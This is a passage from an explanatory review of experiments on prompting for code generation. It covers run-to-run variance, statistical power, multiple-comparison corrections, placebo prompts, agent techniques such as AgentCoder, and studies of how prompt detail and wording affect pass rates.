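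Newer models' scores still vary between runs, though some vary much less than others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested agents on making programs faster, with GPT-6 Astra among the models, and found a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.4 points across independent runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested models on web applications that change over ten requests. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

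A few repetitions may not be enough to rank two setups. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Miller explains why lowering the temperature is not a good way to get steadier scores. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time, it may answer correctly every time at temperature zero, while a question it gets right 40% of the time may become a certain failure. The variation between runs then becomes variation between tasks, which repeating the experiment can't average out. A lower temperature can also change what the experiment measures. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and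 20.4% at temperature zero.

### More runs or more tasks

A better way to tell two prompts apart is to run each one several times on every task and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to be told apart if they are tested on separate tasks, about 8 points if they are tested on the same tasks, and 2 to 4 points if they are tested on the same tasks and many runs are averaged.

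Averaging repeated runs can't show how a prompt would do on tasks outside the set. Someone who runs two prompts a thousand times on 17 tasks knows almost exactly how they compare on those tasks, but may still be wrong about how they compare on others.

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks an experiment needs. The formula depends on power, which is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If run-to-run variation is the same for both prompts, the formula becomes

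n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks, δ is the true gap, and K is the number of runs of each prompt per task. The term σ² measures how much single runs vary on the same task, and ω² measures how much the prompt's effect varies from task to task. Extra runs shrink only the σ² term.

With a true gap of 10 points and Miller's illustrative values of ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6, an experiment needs about 349 tasks at one run per task, 174 at three runs, and 113 at ten. Even with infinitely many runs, it would need 87. Miller chose these values for comparing two different models. Two prompts for the same model probably differ less from task to task, so ω² would be smaller and extra runs would help more.

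In the extreme case, a change of prompt affects every task equally, so ω² is zero and extra runs can fully replace tasks. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, assumes this when it estimates that detecting a 1-point difference between two agents takes 4,735 tasks with two runs each, or 1,184 tasks with eight. A true difference of 1 point is therefore too small for nearly all the benchmarks described so far to detect.

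An experiment on instruction files found no measurable effect on correctness. It had 17 tasks for one agent and 15 for another, with three runs per condition. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used simulation to estimate how often such an experiment would detect a real effect. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. With 17 tasks and three runs, an experiment would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

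In Khatri's simulation, going from three runs to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect on 17 tasks from 13% to 58%. That is a large improvement, although Khatri concludes that adding runs "barely helps". An experiment with 58% power still misses a real effect about two times in five.

Treating 17 tasks run three times each as 51 independent tasks makes the confidence interval too narrow. Khatri avoided this by averaging the three runs of each task and counting each task once. Tasks from the same repository can also succeed or fail together, in which case the number of repositories matters too.

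### Floor, ceiling and borderline tasks

Borderline tasks, where a change of prompt is most likely to matter, can be a small part of a benchmark. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged agent, built on a small Google model, eight times on each of 128 repository tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in some runs but not others. Those 35 borderline tasks produced all the variation between runs.

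Having many tasks that a model never solves (the floor) or always solves (the ceiling) dilutes the measured effect of a prompt. If a better prompt raised the success rate on Nguyen's 35 borderline tasks by 20 points and changed nothing else, the score on all 128 would rise by only 5.5 points.

It therefore makes sense to identify borderline tasks before comparing prompts, but a task that is borderline for one agent may not be for another. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both Claude Code and Codex, six were borderline for only one of them. Codex failed one of these tasks in all nine attempts, while Claude Code solved it in four of nine. On another, Claude Code succeeded every time and Codex six times out of nine. Khatri suggests that studies of instruction files may disagree because each used tasks that were borderline for a different agent.

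A 20-point gain on tasks chosen because the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails them doesn't imply a 20-point gain on a programmer's ordinary work, because the model may already get much of that work right with any prompt.

### Showing that two prompts are equally good

An experiment that is too small will usually give a large p-value even when one prompt is better, so a large p-value doesn't show that two prompts work equally well. To support a claim of "no difference", researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out larger differences in either direction. In practice, they do if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

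İşcan compared four prompts on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and treated two prompts as equivalent if the interval for the difference between their scores stayed within 5 points either way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Popper prompt did better than the plain one on three problems and worse on two. The interval ran from −1.8 to +3.1 points, so the two prompts count as equivalent. But the plain prompt already scored 95.1%, which left less than 5 points to gain, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks.

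İşcan also tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, giving it eight tries per problem. The Popper prompt and a stripped-down version with only its section headings each solved 93 of 164 problems. Each prompt solved 12 problems that the other didn't, which gives an interval of −6.1 to +6.1 percentage points for the difference in their success rates. Because that interval extends beyond 5 points in both directions, the experiment can't establish that the prompts are equivalent to within 5 points, despite their identical scores.

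A narrow interval can also mislead. Khatri bounds the differences between conditions at under 10 points for one agent and under 15 for the other, which is surprisingly tight for so few tasks. But the agents almost always passed or almost always failed most of the tasks, which left little room for a difference, so the bounds partly reflect the choice of tasks. Khatri therefore presents them as descriptive, not as a well-powered equivalence result.

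### Testing many prompts

Prompt engineering usually means trying many versions and keeping the highest-scoring one, which favours versions that scored well by chance. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be 2.8 points above the true value.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 prompts on the 164 problems of HumanEval+. That allows 351 pairwise comparisons for each model, and if all the prompts were equally good, up to about 18 comparisons would have p below 0.05 by chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers compared one of the better prompts with one of the worst and reported p = 0.004. Their figures imply that the better prompt solved 22 problems that the worse one missed, and the worse one solved 6 that the better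 one missed. This would be good evidence if they had chosen the pair in advance, but it's much weaker because they picked it from 351 after seeing the scores. They report no correction for the number of comparisons.

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which here gives a threshold of 0.00014. The GPT-4o-mini result does not meet it. Another comparison, for GPT-4o, split about 25 problems to 4, which gives a p-value of 0.0001 and just passes. Holm's method is a little less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, a correction for one comparison fewer to the next smallest, and so on until one fails. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison that was run, which matters because comparisons left out of a paper could also have produced a lucky result.

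The cleanest way to guard against a chance result is to test the winning prompt again on new tasks. Nguyen tried several changes to an agent, and three of them led by 1.0 to 6.2 points in the first round. Nguyen then tested each of the three once on new tasks. Two did slightly worse than the unchanged agent, and the third did 4.1 points better (p = 0.0405).

Nguyen had set the p-value threshold at 0.025 beforehand, so the third change failed as well. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the result could have picked 0.05 and announced a success. Pre-registration means fixing the hypothesis, the tasks and the decision rule in advance, preferably in public. İşcan pre-registered by committing the hypotheses to a public code history before collecting the data.

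### Control prompts of equal length

The extra length of an elaborate prompt might change the score, whatever the added text contains. To check for this, a few experiments now include a control prompt that is as long as the elaborate one but lacks the element being tested, much as drug trials include a placebo.

İşcan's placebo was as long as the Popper prompt but gave only general advice on good programming. With the small Qwen model and eight tries per problem, the plain prompt solved 34.8% of the problems, the Popper prompt 56.7% and the placebo 54.3%. Without the placebo, the 22-point gain would have seemed to come from Popper's ideas. The placebo contained advice, though, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone helps.

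Meaningless filler is not a neutral control either. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), researchers gave models a block of comments another model had written about the task, and in a control condition they replaced it with random text of the same length. The random text lowered pass@1 by 17.9% on average. An elaborate prompt compared only with filler could therefore look better than it is. It is safer to test the short prompt as well, to see whether the elaborate prompt helps or the filler hurts.

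Researchers can test execution feedback in the same way. In another study by İşcan, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), small models got four attempts at each of 40 hard tasks. They passed the visible tests on 10 tasks when the prompt included real information about their earlier errors, and on 12 when it had the same form but lacked the useful details. As İşcan notes, this doesn't prove the two prompts equivalent, but it also doesn't support the claim that the error information helped these models.

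### A checklist for judging a prompt comparison

- How many tasks were there? With fewer than about 100, expect the experiment to miss anything but a very large effect.
- Did both prompts face the same tasks, with the same model, tools and settings?
- How many tasks did only one of the prompts solve, and which way did they split?
- How many times did the researchers run each prompt, and is the gap larger than the gap between two runs of the same prompt?
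- How many of the tasks were borderline for this particular model?
- How many prompts did the researchers try, and did they test the winner on tasks they hadn't used to choose it?
- Did they fix the main comparison and the decision rule before seeing the results?
- If the claim is that the prompts work equally well, how large a difference does the confidence interval still allow?
- If the longer prompt won, did a control of similar length do just as well, and did the longer prompt tell the model something about the task that the shorter one left out?

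## Experiments on prompting techniques

To test a prompting technique, researchers keep the description of each task the same, change the instructions around it, and count how many programs pass the tests. If the longer prompt adds no facts about the task, any gain must come from its wording or its procedure. But several experiments also changed the information the model had about the task, and their largest gains came mostly from that change.

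### Chain-of-thought and cooperating agents on HumanEval

In late 2023, elaborate techniques seemed to improve results enough to justify the extra effort. Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, used plain prompts and measured a pass@1 of 82.7% for one version of GPT-4 and 85.7% for a newer one. They cite 91.0% for Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again, and 94.4% for Language Agent Tree Search, which explores many partial solutions as branches of a tree. Those two scores come from other researchers' experiments, so the gap of 5 to 12 points between plain and elaborate prompting is only a rough estimate.

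A year later, GPT-4o scored 90.4% with a plain prompt, close to the 91.0% that GPT-4 had reached with Reflexion. Wang and colleagues then tested four published approaches on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, running each three times on HumanEval's 164 problems.

| Approach | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9% | 95.7% |
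| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without execution feedback | 87.8% | 89.6% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by 1.1 points on GPT-4o, about two problems, and by 0.2 points on o1-mini. OpenAI's restrictions kept o1-mini from writing out its reasoning, so the researchers gave it reasoning that GPT-4o had written. The o1-mini result did not differ significantly from its result with the plain prompt (p > 0.10).

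*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that a bare "think step by step" instruction often lowers scores, because the model makes mistakes in its written reasoning and then follows them in the code.

Self-collaboration assigns the roles of analyst, coder and tester to three copies of a model. It gained half a point on GPT-4o and 1.8 points on o1-mini. AgentCoder and LDB, the two approaches with larger gains on GPT-4o, both run the generated code.

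### How AgentCoder and LDB work

AgentCoder divides the job among a programmer, a test designer and a test executor.

1. The programmer writes a function from the problem description.
2. The test designer writes test cases for it.
3. The test executor runs the function on those cases and sends the results back to the programmer.
4. The programmer revises the function, and the cycle repeats.

For the restaurant bill, the test designer might write a test that checks whether the shares returned by `split_bill(1000, 3)` add up to 1000. If the first draft returns `[333, 333, 333]`, the executor reports a total of 999, and the programmer tries again with that result in the prompt.

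LDB gives the model more detail about a failure. It cuts the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from beginning to end without branching, and records the value of each variable after each block. The model then checks these values against the task description, one block at a time. Suppose the first block of `split_bill` correctly computes a share of 333 and a remainder of 1, and the second builds a list of three 333s without using the remainder. The recorded values are right after the first block and wrong after the second, so the mistake must be in the second block.

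### What is left without execution feedback

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation that removed the test results and the rounds of revision but kept the roles and the rest of the prompts. AgentCoder's score on GPT-4o fell from 96.3% to 87.8%, below the plain prompt's 90.4%. The other two approaches that used feedback scored 90.2% and 91.5% without it, too close to the plain prompt's score to rule out chance.

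On o1-mini, AgentCoder without feedback scored 89.6%, compared with 93.9% for the plain prompt. The plain prompt solved seven more problems on o1-mini and four more on GPT-4o. These gaps are weak evidence that the roles do harm, but it's hard to argue from these results that they help.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these approaches help because of the test results and the repairs, and that how the prompts are worded matters little. That is probably right, but the ablation removed the information from the tests and the extra attempts together. AgentCoder may call the model many times for one problem, whereas the plain prompt calls it once. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed to give the plain prompt the same number of calls and a way to choose among the answers.

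Their experiments on translating programs between Java and Python show that feedback has to be accurate. UniTrans has the model write test cases for the translated program, then puts them in the prompt. With o1-mini, it got 68.2% of Python-to-Java translations right with execution feedback and 54.8% without it. A plain prompt with one example got 80.3%. The researchers checked the generated tests by hand and found that some misrepresented the original program. Without execution feedback to expose these errors, the model reasoned from false information.

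The prompt change with the largest effect in the study was on the same task, and it concerned the output format rather than reasoning. With a bare request, GPT-4o got none of the Python-to-Java translations right, and o1-mini got 8.5%. The models could already translate the code, but they often returned a complete Java class where the tests expected a single function. One example showing the expected form raised the scores to 77.6% and 80.3%.

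### Testing the conclusion against the ceiling

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that prompting techniques lose value as models improve, especially with reasoning models. HumanEval is a poor test of this because GPT-4o failed only about 16 problems with the plain prompt and o1-mini about 10. A technique that fixed a third of o1-mini's failures would raise its score by only two percentage points.

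Measured by the share of failures removed, LDB was about as useful to o1-mini (39%) as to GPT-4o (43%), although its gain in points fell from 4.1 to 2.4. AgentCoder fits the claim of diminishing returns, since it removed 61% of failures on GPT-4o and 20% on o1-mini. Self-collaboration shows the opposite pattern, with 5% on GPT-4o and 30% on o1-mini. But o1-mini had only 10 failures, so a single problem changes its shares by 10 percentage points, and these results can't show whether the techniques stop working on reasoning models.

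The small gain from chain-of-thought is more informative. Chain-of-thought and AgentCoder started with the same 16 failures on GPT-4o, but chain-of-thought removed about two of them and AgentCoder removed about ten, a difference the ceiling can't explain.

A prompting technique has more room to improve results on a harder benchmark. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) built such a benchmark, CodePromptEval, from 221 Python functions that programmers had written for real projects. GPT-4o wrote a correct function for only 52.2% of the benchmark's prompts, Llama3-70B for 50.5% and Mistral-22B for 46.9%.

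### CodePromptEval: five additions in every combination

Khojah and colleagues tested five additions to a prompt:

- **Few-shot:** two examples of an input to the function and the correct output.
- **Persona:** a developer who follows good coding practices.
- **Chain-of-thought:** an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step.
- **Signature:** the line of code that gives the function's name and its inputs.
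- **Packages:** a list of the libraries available to the function.

Each of the five elements can be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts per function and 7,072 prompts in all. The researchers ran every prompt three times on each model at a temperature of 0.2. Any given element appears in half of the prompts, so each comparison draws on thousands of answers. The design also lets the researchers test whether two elements work better together than apart.

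With GPT-4o, pass@1 ranged from 47.1% to 57.5%. The best prompt combined the signature with the examples. The worst added only the chain-of-thought instruction and did worse than a prompt with no additions. In a statistical analysis of all 32 combinations of the five techniques, the signature helped every model and the examples helped two of the three. Persona, chain-of-thought and the package list had no significant effect on correctness for any model. Using all five together was worse than using only the signature and the examples.

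The two elements that helped, few-shot examples and the function signature, were the only ones that told the model what the function should do. Like the examples for the restaurant bill, the few-shot examples here describe the function being tested. For the task "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format," the signature `hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)` shows that the function also takes a time zone, which the task description doesn't mention. Without signatures, many functions crashed because the model had guessed the wrong number or order of inputs.

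The content of a prompt can also mislead a model. One of the two examples for `hydrate_time` converts an input of 4523 to 01:15:23, which is right for seconds, but the function takes nanoseconds. When the package list included a local package that the model didn't know, the model sometimes tried to import functions that don't exist.

The benchmark's 52% pass rate leaves room for better prompts to raise scores, but some tasks may be too hard for any prompting technique to help. In 144 of the 221 tasks, the original function uses other code from its own class, file or project, and the prompts didn't include that code. Pass rates were close to 90% for functions that need only Python's standard library, and as low as 31% for functions that rely on the rest of their class. Chain-of-thought can't reveal the contents of a file the model hasn't seen. The null results for persona and chain-of-thought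 are therefore more convincing than they would be on HumanEval, but either technique could have made a difference on fewer tasks than the average pass rate suggests.

Functions written under the persona had slightly fewer "code smells", which are patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain, but were also slightly less correct. Research outside programming has found larger effects. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) cites gains of 10% to 60% from role-playing on certain reasoning tasks, and losses of up to 30% when the persona includes irrelevant details. The developer persona in CodePromptEval was relevant to every task but didn't make the code more correct.

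### System prompts in two languages and four model sizes

The makers of a coding tool can also lengthen its system prompt. Cheng and Mastropolao (2026) wrote five system prompts of increasing length, from 21 to 117 tokens, for *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*. All five describe the model as "a highly skilled code generator". The second adds a rule to follow the function's signature, the third a rule to handle invalid inputs, the fourth an instruction to think step by step in private, and the fifth a requirement to cover enough edge cases to pass all potential tests. The rules are the same for every task, so they give the model little information about any particular function.

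The researchers tested these prompts on 230 Java and 230 Python tasks from CoderEval, which is also the source of CodePromptEval's functions. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a general model from OpenAI, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family trained specifically for code. They ran each prompt with no examples, with the same three examples for every task, and with three examples that a search program picked for their similarity to the task. Unlike the examples in CodePromptEval, these show solutions to other problems.

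The table gives pass@1 on the Java tasks at temperature zero.

| Model and examples | Shortest system prompt | Longest system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, no examples | 32.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 32B, no examples | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 32B, fixed examples | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed examples | 14.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 32B, similar examples | 17.8% | 34.3% |
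| GPT-OSS-20B, similar examples | 26.1% | 39.6% |

Longer system prompts without examples made little difference. The researchers compared a longer prompt with the shortest one on pass@1 64 times, across four models, two languages and two temperatures. One comparison showed a significant gain, and five showed significant losses. All five losses were for the smallest model, which apparently performed worse with the extra rules. The gain, from 37.4% to 42.6%, was for the largest Qwen model on Java with the "think step by step" prompt, but the difference was not significant at temperature 1.

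Fixed examples sharply reduced the larger models' success in Java. Qwen 32B solved 37.4% of the tasks with the shortest prompt alone and 7.0% when the prompt also contained three solved examples. Longer system prompts recovered much of the loss. In Python, neither the fixed nor the similar examples caused such a drop, and none of the differences in pass@1 between system prompts was significant. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that Java's stricter type rules and longer syntax give a prompt more opportunities to help or hurt.

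This pattern makes some of the paper's statistics overstate the benefit of elaborate prompts. The significance tests compare each system prompt with the shortest one under the same examples, so a large gain may only be a recovery from the damage the examples did. The paper also measures effects with odds ratios, which here divide the number of tasks that only the longer prompt solved by the number that only the shortest one solved. In one case the paper reports a ratio of 19 and describes the code as that many times more likely to be correct. The figures imply that the longer prompt alone solved 38 tasks and the shortest alone solved 2. The chance that at least one of five answers was correct was 1.5 times as high, at 47.0% with the longer prompt and 31.3% with the shortest. The shortest prompt without any examples scored 42.6%.

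The strongest evidence for elaborate prompts comes from GPT-OSS-20B on Java at temperature 1. It scored 44.8% with similar examples and the longest system prompt, compared with 37.8% for the shortest prompt without examples. That would be a useful gain, but 44.8% was the highest score among 15 combinations, and both setups scored 39.6% at temperature 0.

One task in the paper shows how such differences can arise. Qwen 32B solved it under only one of the five system prompts, the one with an instruction to reason privately. Under the shortest prompt, the model treated the variable `buffer` as one of Java's buffer objects, but the project's code stores it as a plain array of bytes. A model that has only a description of one method must guess such details, and a small change in the prompt can change the guess. If the prompt had stated the type of `buffer`, the model would not have had to guess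 it.

### Flattery, favours and threats

Users often plead with a model, praise it or threaten it, and some believe that this improves the code. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*. They took seven tactics from a standard organisational psychology questionnaire on how people try to influence their colleagues, and turned them into short texts placed before each task. One praises the model ("I really admire your skill in coding"), another asks for a favour as a friend, and others appeal to official policy, offer credit in return, or explain why the task matters. In the pressure prompt, the user says they will be watching and warns of "very negative consequences". A second version of the pressure prompt and a neutral one-sentence request brought the total to nine conditions.

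The researchers ran them on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three were Llama models with 8 billion to several hundred billion parameters, one was a Llama model trained to reason, and one was Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning turned off. The tasks were 1,055 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and 485 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models wrote about 180,000 answers in total.

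On LiveCodeBench, no tactic was significantly better than the neutral request at producing correct code. Both pressure prompts were worse (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03) and led to more security warnings from an automatic checker. The effect on correctness was small, with the choice of tactic accounting for about 1.5% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The p-values warrant some caution because the researchers analysed pass-or-fail results with a statistical model designed for counts and used only the first of their three runs.

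To illustrate the effect, the paper prints two answers by Llama 3.1 to the same problem, which asks for the smallest number of characters left over after cutting dictionary words out of a string. It presents the answer to the neutral prompt as correct and the answer to the pressure prompt as wrong, but the neutral answer, as printed, is also wrong. For the string "abcde" and the words "abcd" and "de", it returns 3, but taking out "abcd" leaves only one letter. A single pair of answers would be weak evidence even if the neutral one were correct.

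On SWE-bench Verified, the tactics had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.45). This result is less informative than the one from LiveCodeBench because the models had to write a patch in a single response, without an agent's tools, and even the best of them produced valid Python only 57% of the time. The tone of the prompt is unlikely to matter much for patches that can't run.

LiveCodeBench is a better test of prompt wording than HumanEval or CodePromptEval. Its problems give the model all the information it needs, and many are hard enough that these models fail them. Better wording could therefore have raised scores, but the only measurable effect was that threats lowered them slightly.

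### The NestJS study and its quality score

Some researchers report large gains from elaborate prompts. In *Systematic Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Backend API Generation*, Sharma compared five prompts for writing parts of a web server in NestJS, a TypeScript framework. The tasks included registering a user, updating a profile and creating an order. The average quality score rose with each more elaborate prompt.

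| Prompt | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 71.6 |
| Persona of a senior architect | 81.3 |
| Step-by-step design | 83.7 |
| List of constraints | 86.9 |
| Write, review and revise | 88.7 |

The "24% relative improvement" in the paper's summary is the 17.1-point gain from the plain request to the last prompt. The score is weighted 40% on the share of automatic tests that pass, 20% on security, 15% on architecture, 15% on completeness and 10% on efficiency. Sharma scored security, architecture and completeness with checklists.

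The longer prompts ask for many of the things on those checklists. The constraints prompt tells the model to validate input with DTOs (classes that define what data a request may contain) and to separate controllers from services. The security checklist awards a point for DTO validation, and the architecture checklist awards points for using DTOs and separating controllers from services. Even the persona prompt, which should test only the role, asks for DTO validation, a clean service architecture and robust error handling. The plain request says only to follow the standard NestJS structure. So the study shows that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt asks for it, but it is not evidence that personas or self-review help.

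The three checklists account for about 11 points of the gain. The rest comes from the tests, where the average share passed rose from 74.4% to 92.4%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because test results don't depend on anyone's taste in architecture. Instructions about security and error handling probably explain part of this rise too, because the tests check that the server prevents duplicate registrations and enforces authorization. Because the figure averages partial scores, it doesn't show how many programs passed every test, which one-shot success requires.

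The experiment was also very small. It ran each prompt once on each of five tasks with one unnamed model, 25 runs in total. The five prompts ranked in the same order on all five tasks, which is surprisingly consistent for single runs, given how much a language model's output varies from run to run.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The architecture checklist has six yes-or-no items, so an average over five tasks could be 66.7 or 70.0 but not 69.4, which the paper reports for the plain request. Sharma may have skipped items that didn't apply to a task, but doesn't say so. The best prompt's scores for the five parts add up to 89.7, not the 88.7 the paper reports. These discrepancies are small, but together with the size of the study they make the 24% a poor guide to what a longer prompt will do.

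### Replications on newer models

Most prompt experiments published in 2026 still use older models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of the CodePromptEval experiment to see how well the techniques still work from one model generation to the next. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. Even the newer ones, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Large, are no longer current. They chose models whose training data ended before the source benchmark came out in February 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers.

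The researchers tested five prompts on 218 of the 221 functions, dropping three whose examples were incomplete or wrong. The prompts were plain, few-shot, chain-of-thought and two variants of chain-of-thought. One variant tells the model to express its reasoning in code. The other, contrastive chain-of-thought, shows two correct explanations and two wrong ones, which the researchers made by shuffling the names and numbers in a correct explanation.

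The change in the techniques' benefits between older and newer models differed by family. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the gains shrank and some became losses. The newer Qwen model still gained substantially from few-shot examples and the contrastive prompt. Mistral's newer model kept its gains from the contrastive prompt but gained less from the other two reasoning prompts. The few-shot and contrastive prompts both contain examples of what the function should return, so part of the remaining benefit in Qwen and Mistral may come from this information about the task.

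*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) is the closest to a replication on current models. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, ran ten techniques on four models, including a leading commercial one, and then extended the experiment to thirteen models of 2026. Most of the techniques aim to make code more readable, faster or more secure, but Kadam also measured whether the code was correct.

Kadam compared prompting techniques with plain requests that used the same number of model calls, a comparison missing from the work on AgentCoder. For a technique that calls the model eight times, the model also answered the plain request eight times, and an automatic ranking program picked one of the answers. Kadam did this with four, eight and sixteen calls. On quality measures that the ranking program did not use, picking from plain answers matched or beat quality instructions, planning, self-revision, a reviewing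 agent and retrieved examples in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Much of what these techniques had gained over a single answer therefore came from more attempts.

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 of them did better than a single answer at what they were designed to improve. Only one beat the best of several plain answers by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse. Chance would produce about one such win even if none of the 66 had any advantage.

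The effect of prompting techniques on correctness depended heavily on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, almost every technique lowered the pass@1 of the two strongest models, in one case by 9.94 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where Kadam used contest problems published after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam attributes much of the loss on HumanEval+ to the benchmark itself, because these models already score near its maximum and have probably seen its problems in training.

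An easy benchmark can also mislead by hiding a technique's gains while still showing its losses. If a model already solves nearly every problem, making it rewrite its answers could break many correct programs but fix very few wrong ones. This may mostly explain why some studies find that elaborate prompts hurt strong models on HumanEval.

The contest problems avoid both difficulties because they are new to the models and self-contained. Kadam's null result on these problems agrees with Deaconu and colleagues' finding that no tactic beat a neutral request on LiveCodeBench.

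## Experiments on how much the prompt specifies

In other experiments, researchers vary how much detail the prompt gives about the same task and run the resulting programs against the same tests. More detail usually helps, but the gain can be tiny when the short prompt already contains most of the information. In one large experiment, vaguer prompts fixed almost as many programs as they broke.

### Early comparisons on GPT-4 and Copilot

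In *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) had three chatbots invent 26 small Python problems and write four prompts for each. One prompt only described the problem, and another added example tests. The other two gave tests without a description, and one of these also hid the function's name. The researchers gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-4, and counted how many individual tests the programs passed.

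| Prompt | All five models | Without text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 222 of 315 | 201 of 252 |
| Description and example tests | 228 of 315 | 212 of 252 |
| Tests only, function name visible | 231 of 315 | 203 of 252 |
| Tests only, function name hidden | 200 of 315 | 179 of 252 |

Murr and colleagues rank tests alone as the best prompt, but this ranking depends on including text-davinci-002, by far the weakest of the five models. Without it, the description with tests ranks first. The clearest result is that hiding the function's name hurts performance, which shows that a well-chosen name also gives the model information about the task.

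Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code in the editor, on 200 Java methods. Half came from GitHub projects and half from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. They varied eight features of the prompt in every applicable combination, which gave 124,800 prompts. Three of the features concerned only wording, such as present or future tense, and none of those had a significant effect on correctness.

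Examples of inputs and outputs had a small but significant effect on the LeetCode problems. Copilot's code passed all tests for 12.6% of prompts with examples and 11.6% of those without. A short summary of the method's purpose also helped slightly. Stating boundary cases, such as what to do with a missing value, made Copilot add more checks to the GitHub methods without significantly raising the share that passed. Three quarters of all generated methods didn't compile, so on many tasks Copilot was probably too weak for a better prompt to matter.

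### PartialOrderEval

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured how pass@1 changes as a prompt grows from almost nothing to a full description. Their method, PartialOrderEval, turns each problem of an existing benchmark into 41 prompts.

1. GPT-4.1 reads the benchmark's reference solution and describes it step by step, without copying the code.
2. The researchers check that a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, can usually solve the problem from this description, with a pass@1 of at least 0.8. If it can't, they edit the description or generate a new one.
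3. They derive 39 less detailed versions. A small model summarises the description in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words. Other versions keep a random selection of its paragraphs or delete a block of its sentences.
4. The least detailed prompt has no description at all, only the function's signature and any code it needs to run.

The order is "partial" because some pairs of prompts can't be ranked. A 100-word summary is more detailed than a 25-word summary, but two random halves of the same description contain different facts, so neither ranks above the other. The hypothesis is that if one prompt ranks above another, its pass@1 will be at least as high.

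The researchers applied the method to HumanEval and to two parts of ParEval, a suite of scientific programming problems in C++. Each part has 60 problems. One requires ordinary programs, and the other requires programs that use OpenMP, a standard for dividing work among a computer's processor cores. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
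| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, the model scored 79.9% with a 50-word summary, and with a 100-word summary it scored the same as with the full description. The benchmark's original prompts already contain about as much information as the model can use. On the OpenMP problems, the score kept rising up to the full description, which scored 30 points higher than the original prompt. On the ordinary C++ problems, the score rose from 80.0% with the original prompt to 98.3%. Larger models did better at every level of detail and needed fewer words to reach a given score.

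The HumanEval score also fell from 92.1% at 200 words to 86.0% with the full description. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may overload the model. The drop is about ten problems, and each score comes from a single run, so part of it may be chance.

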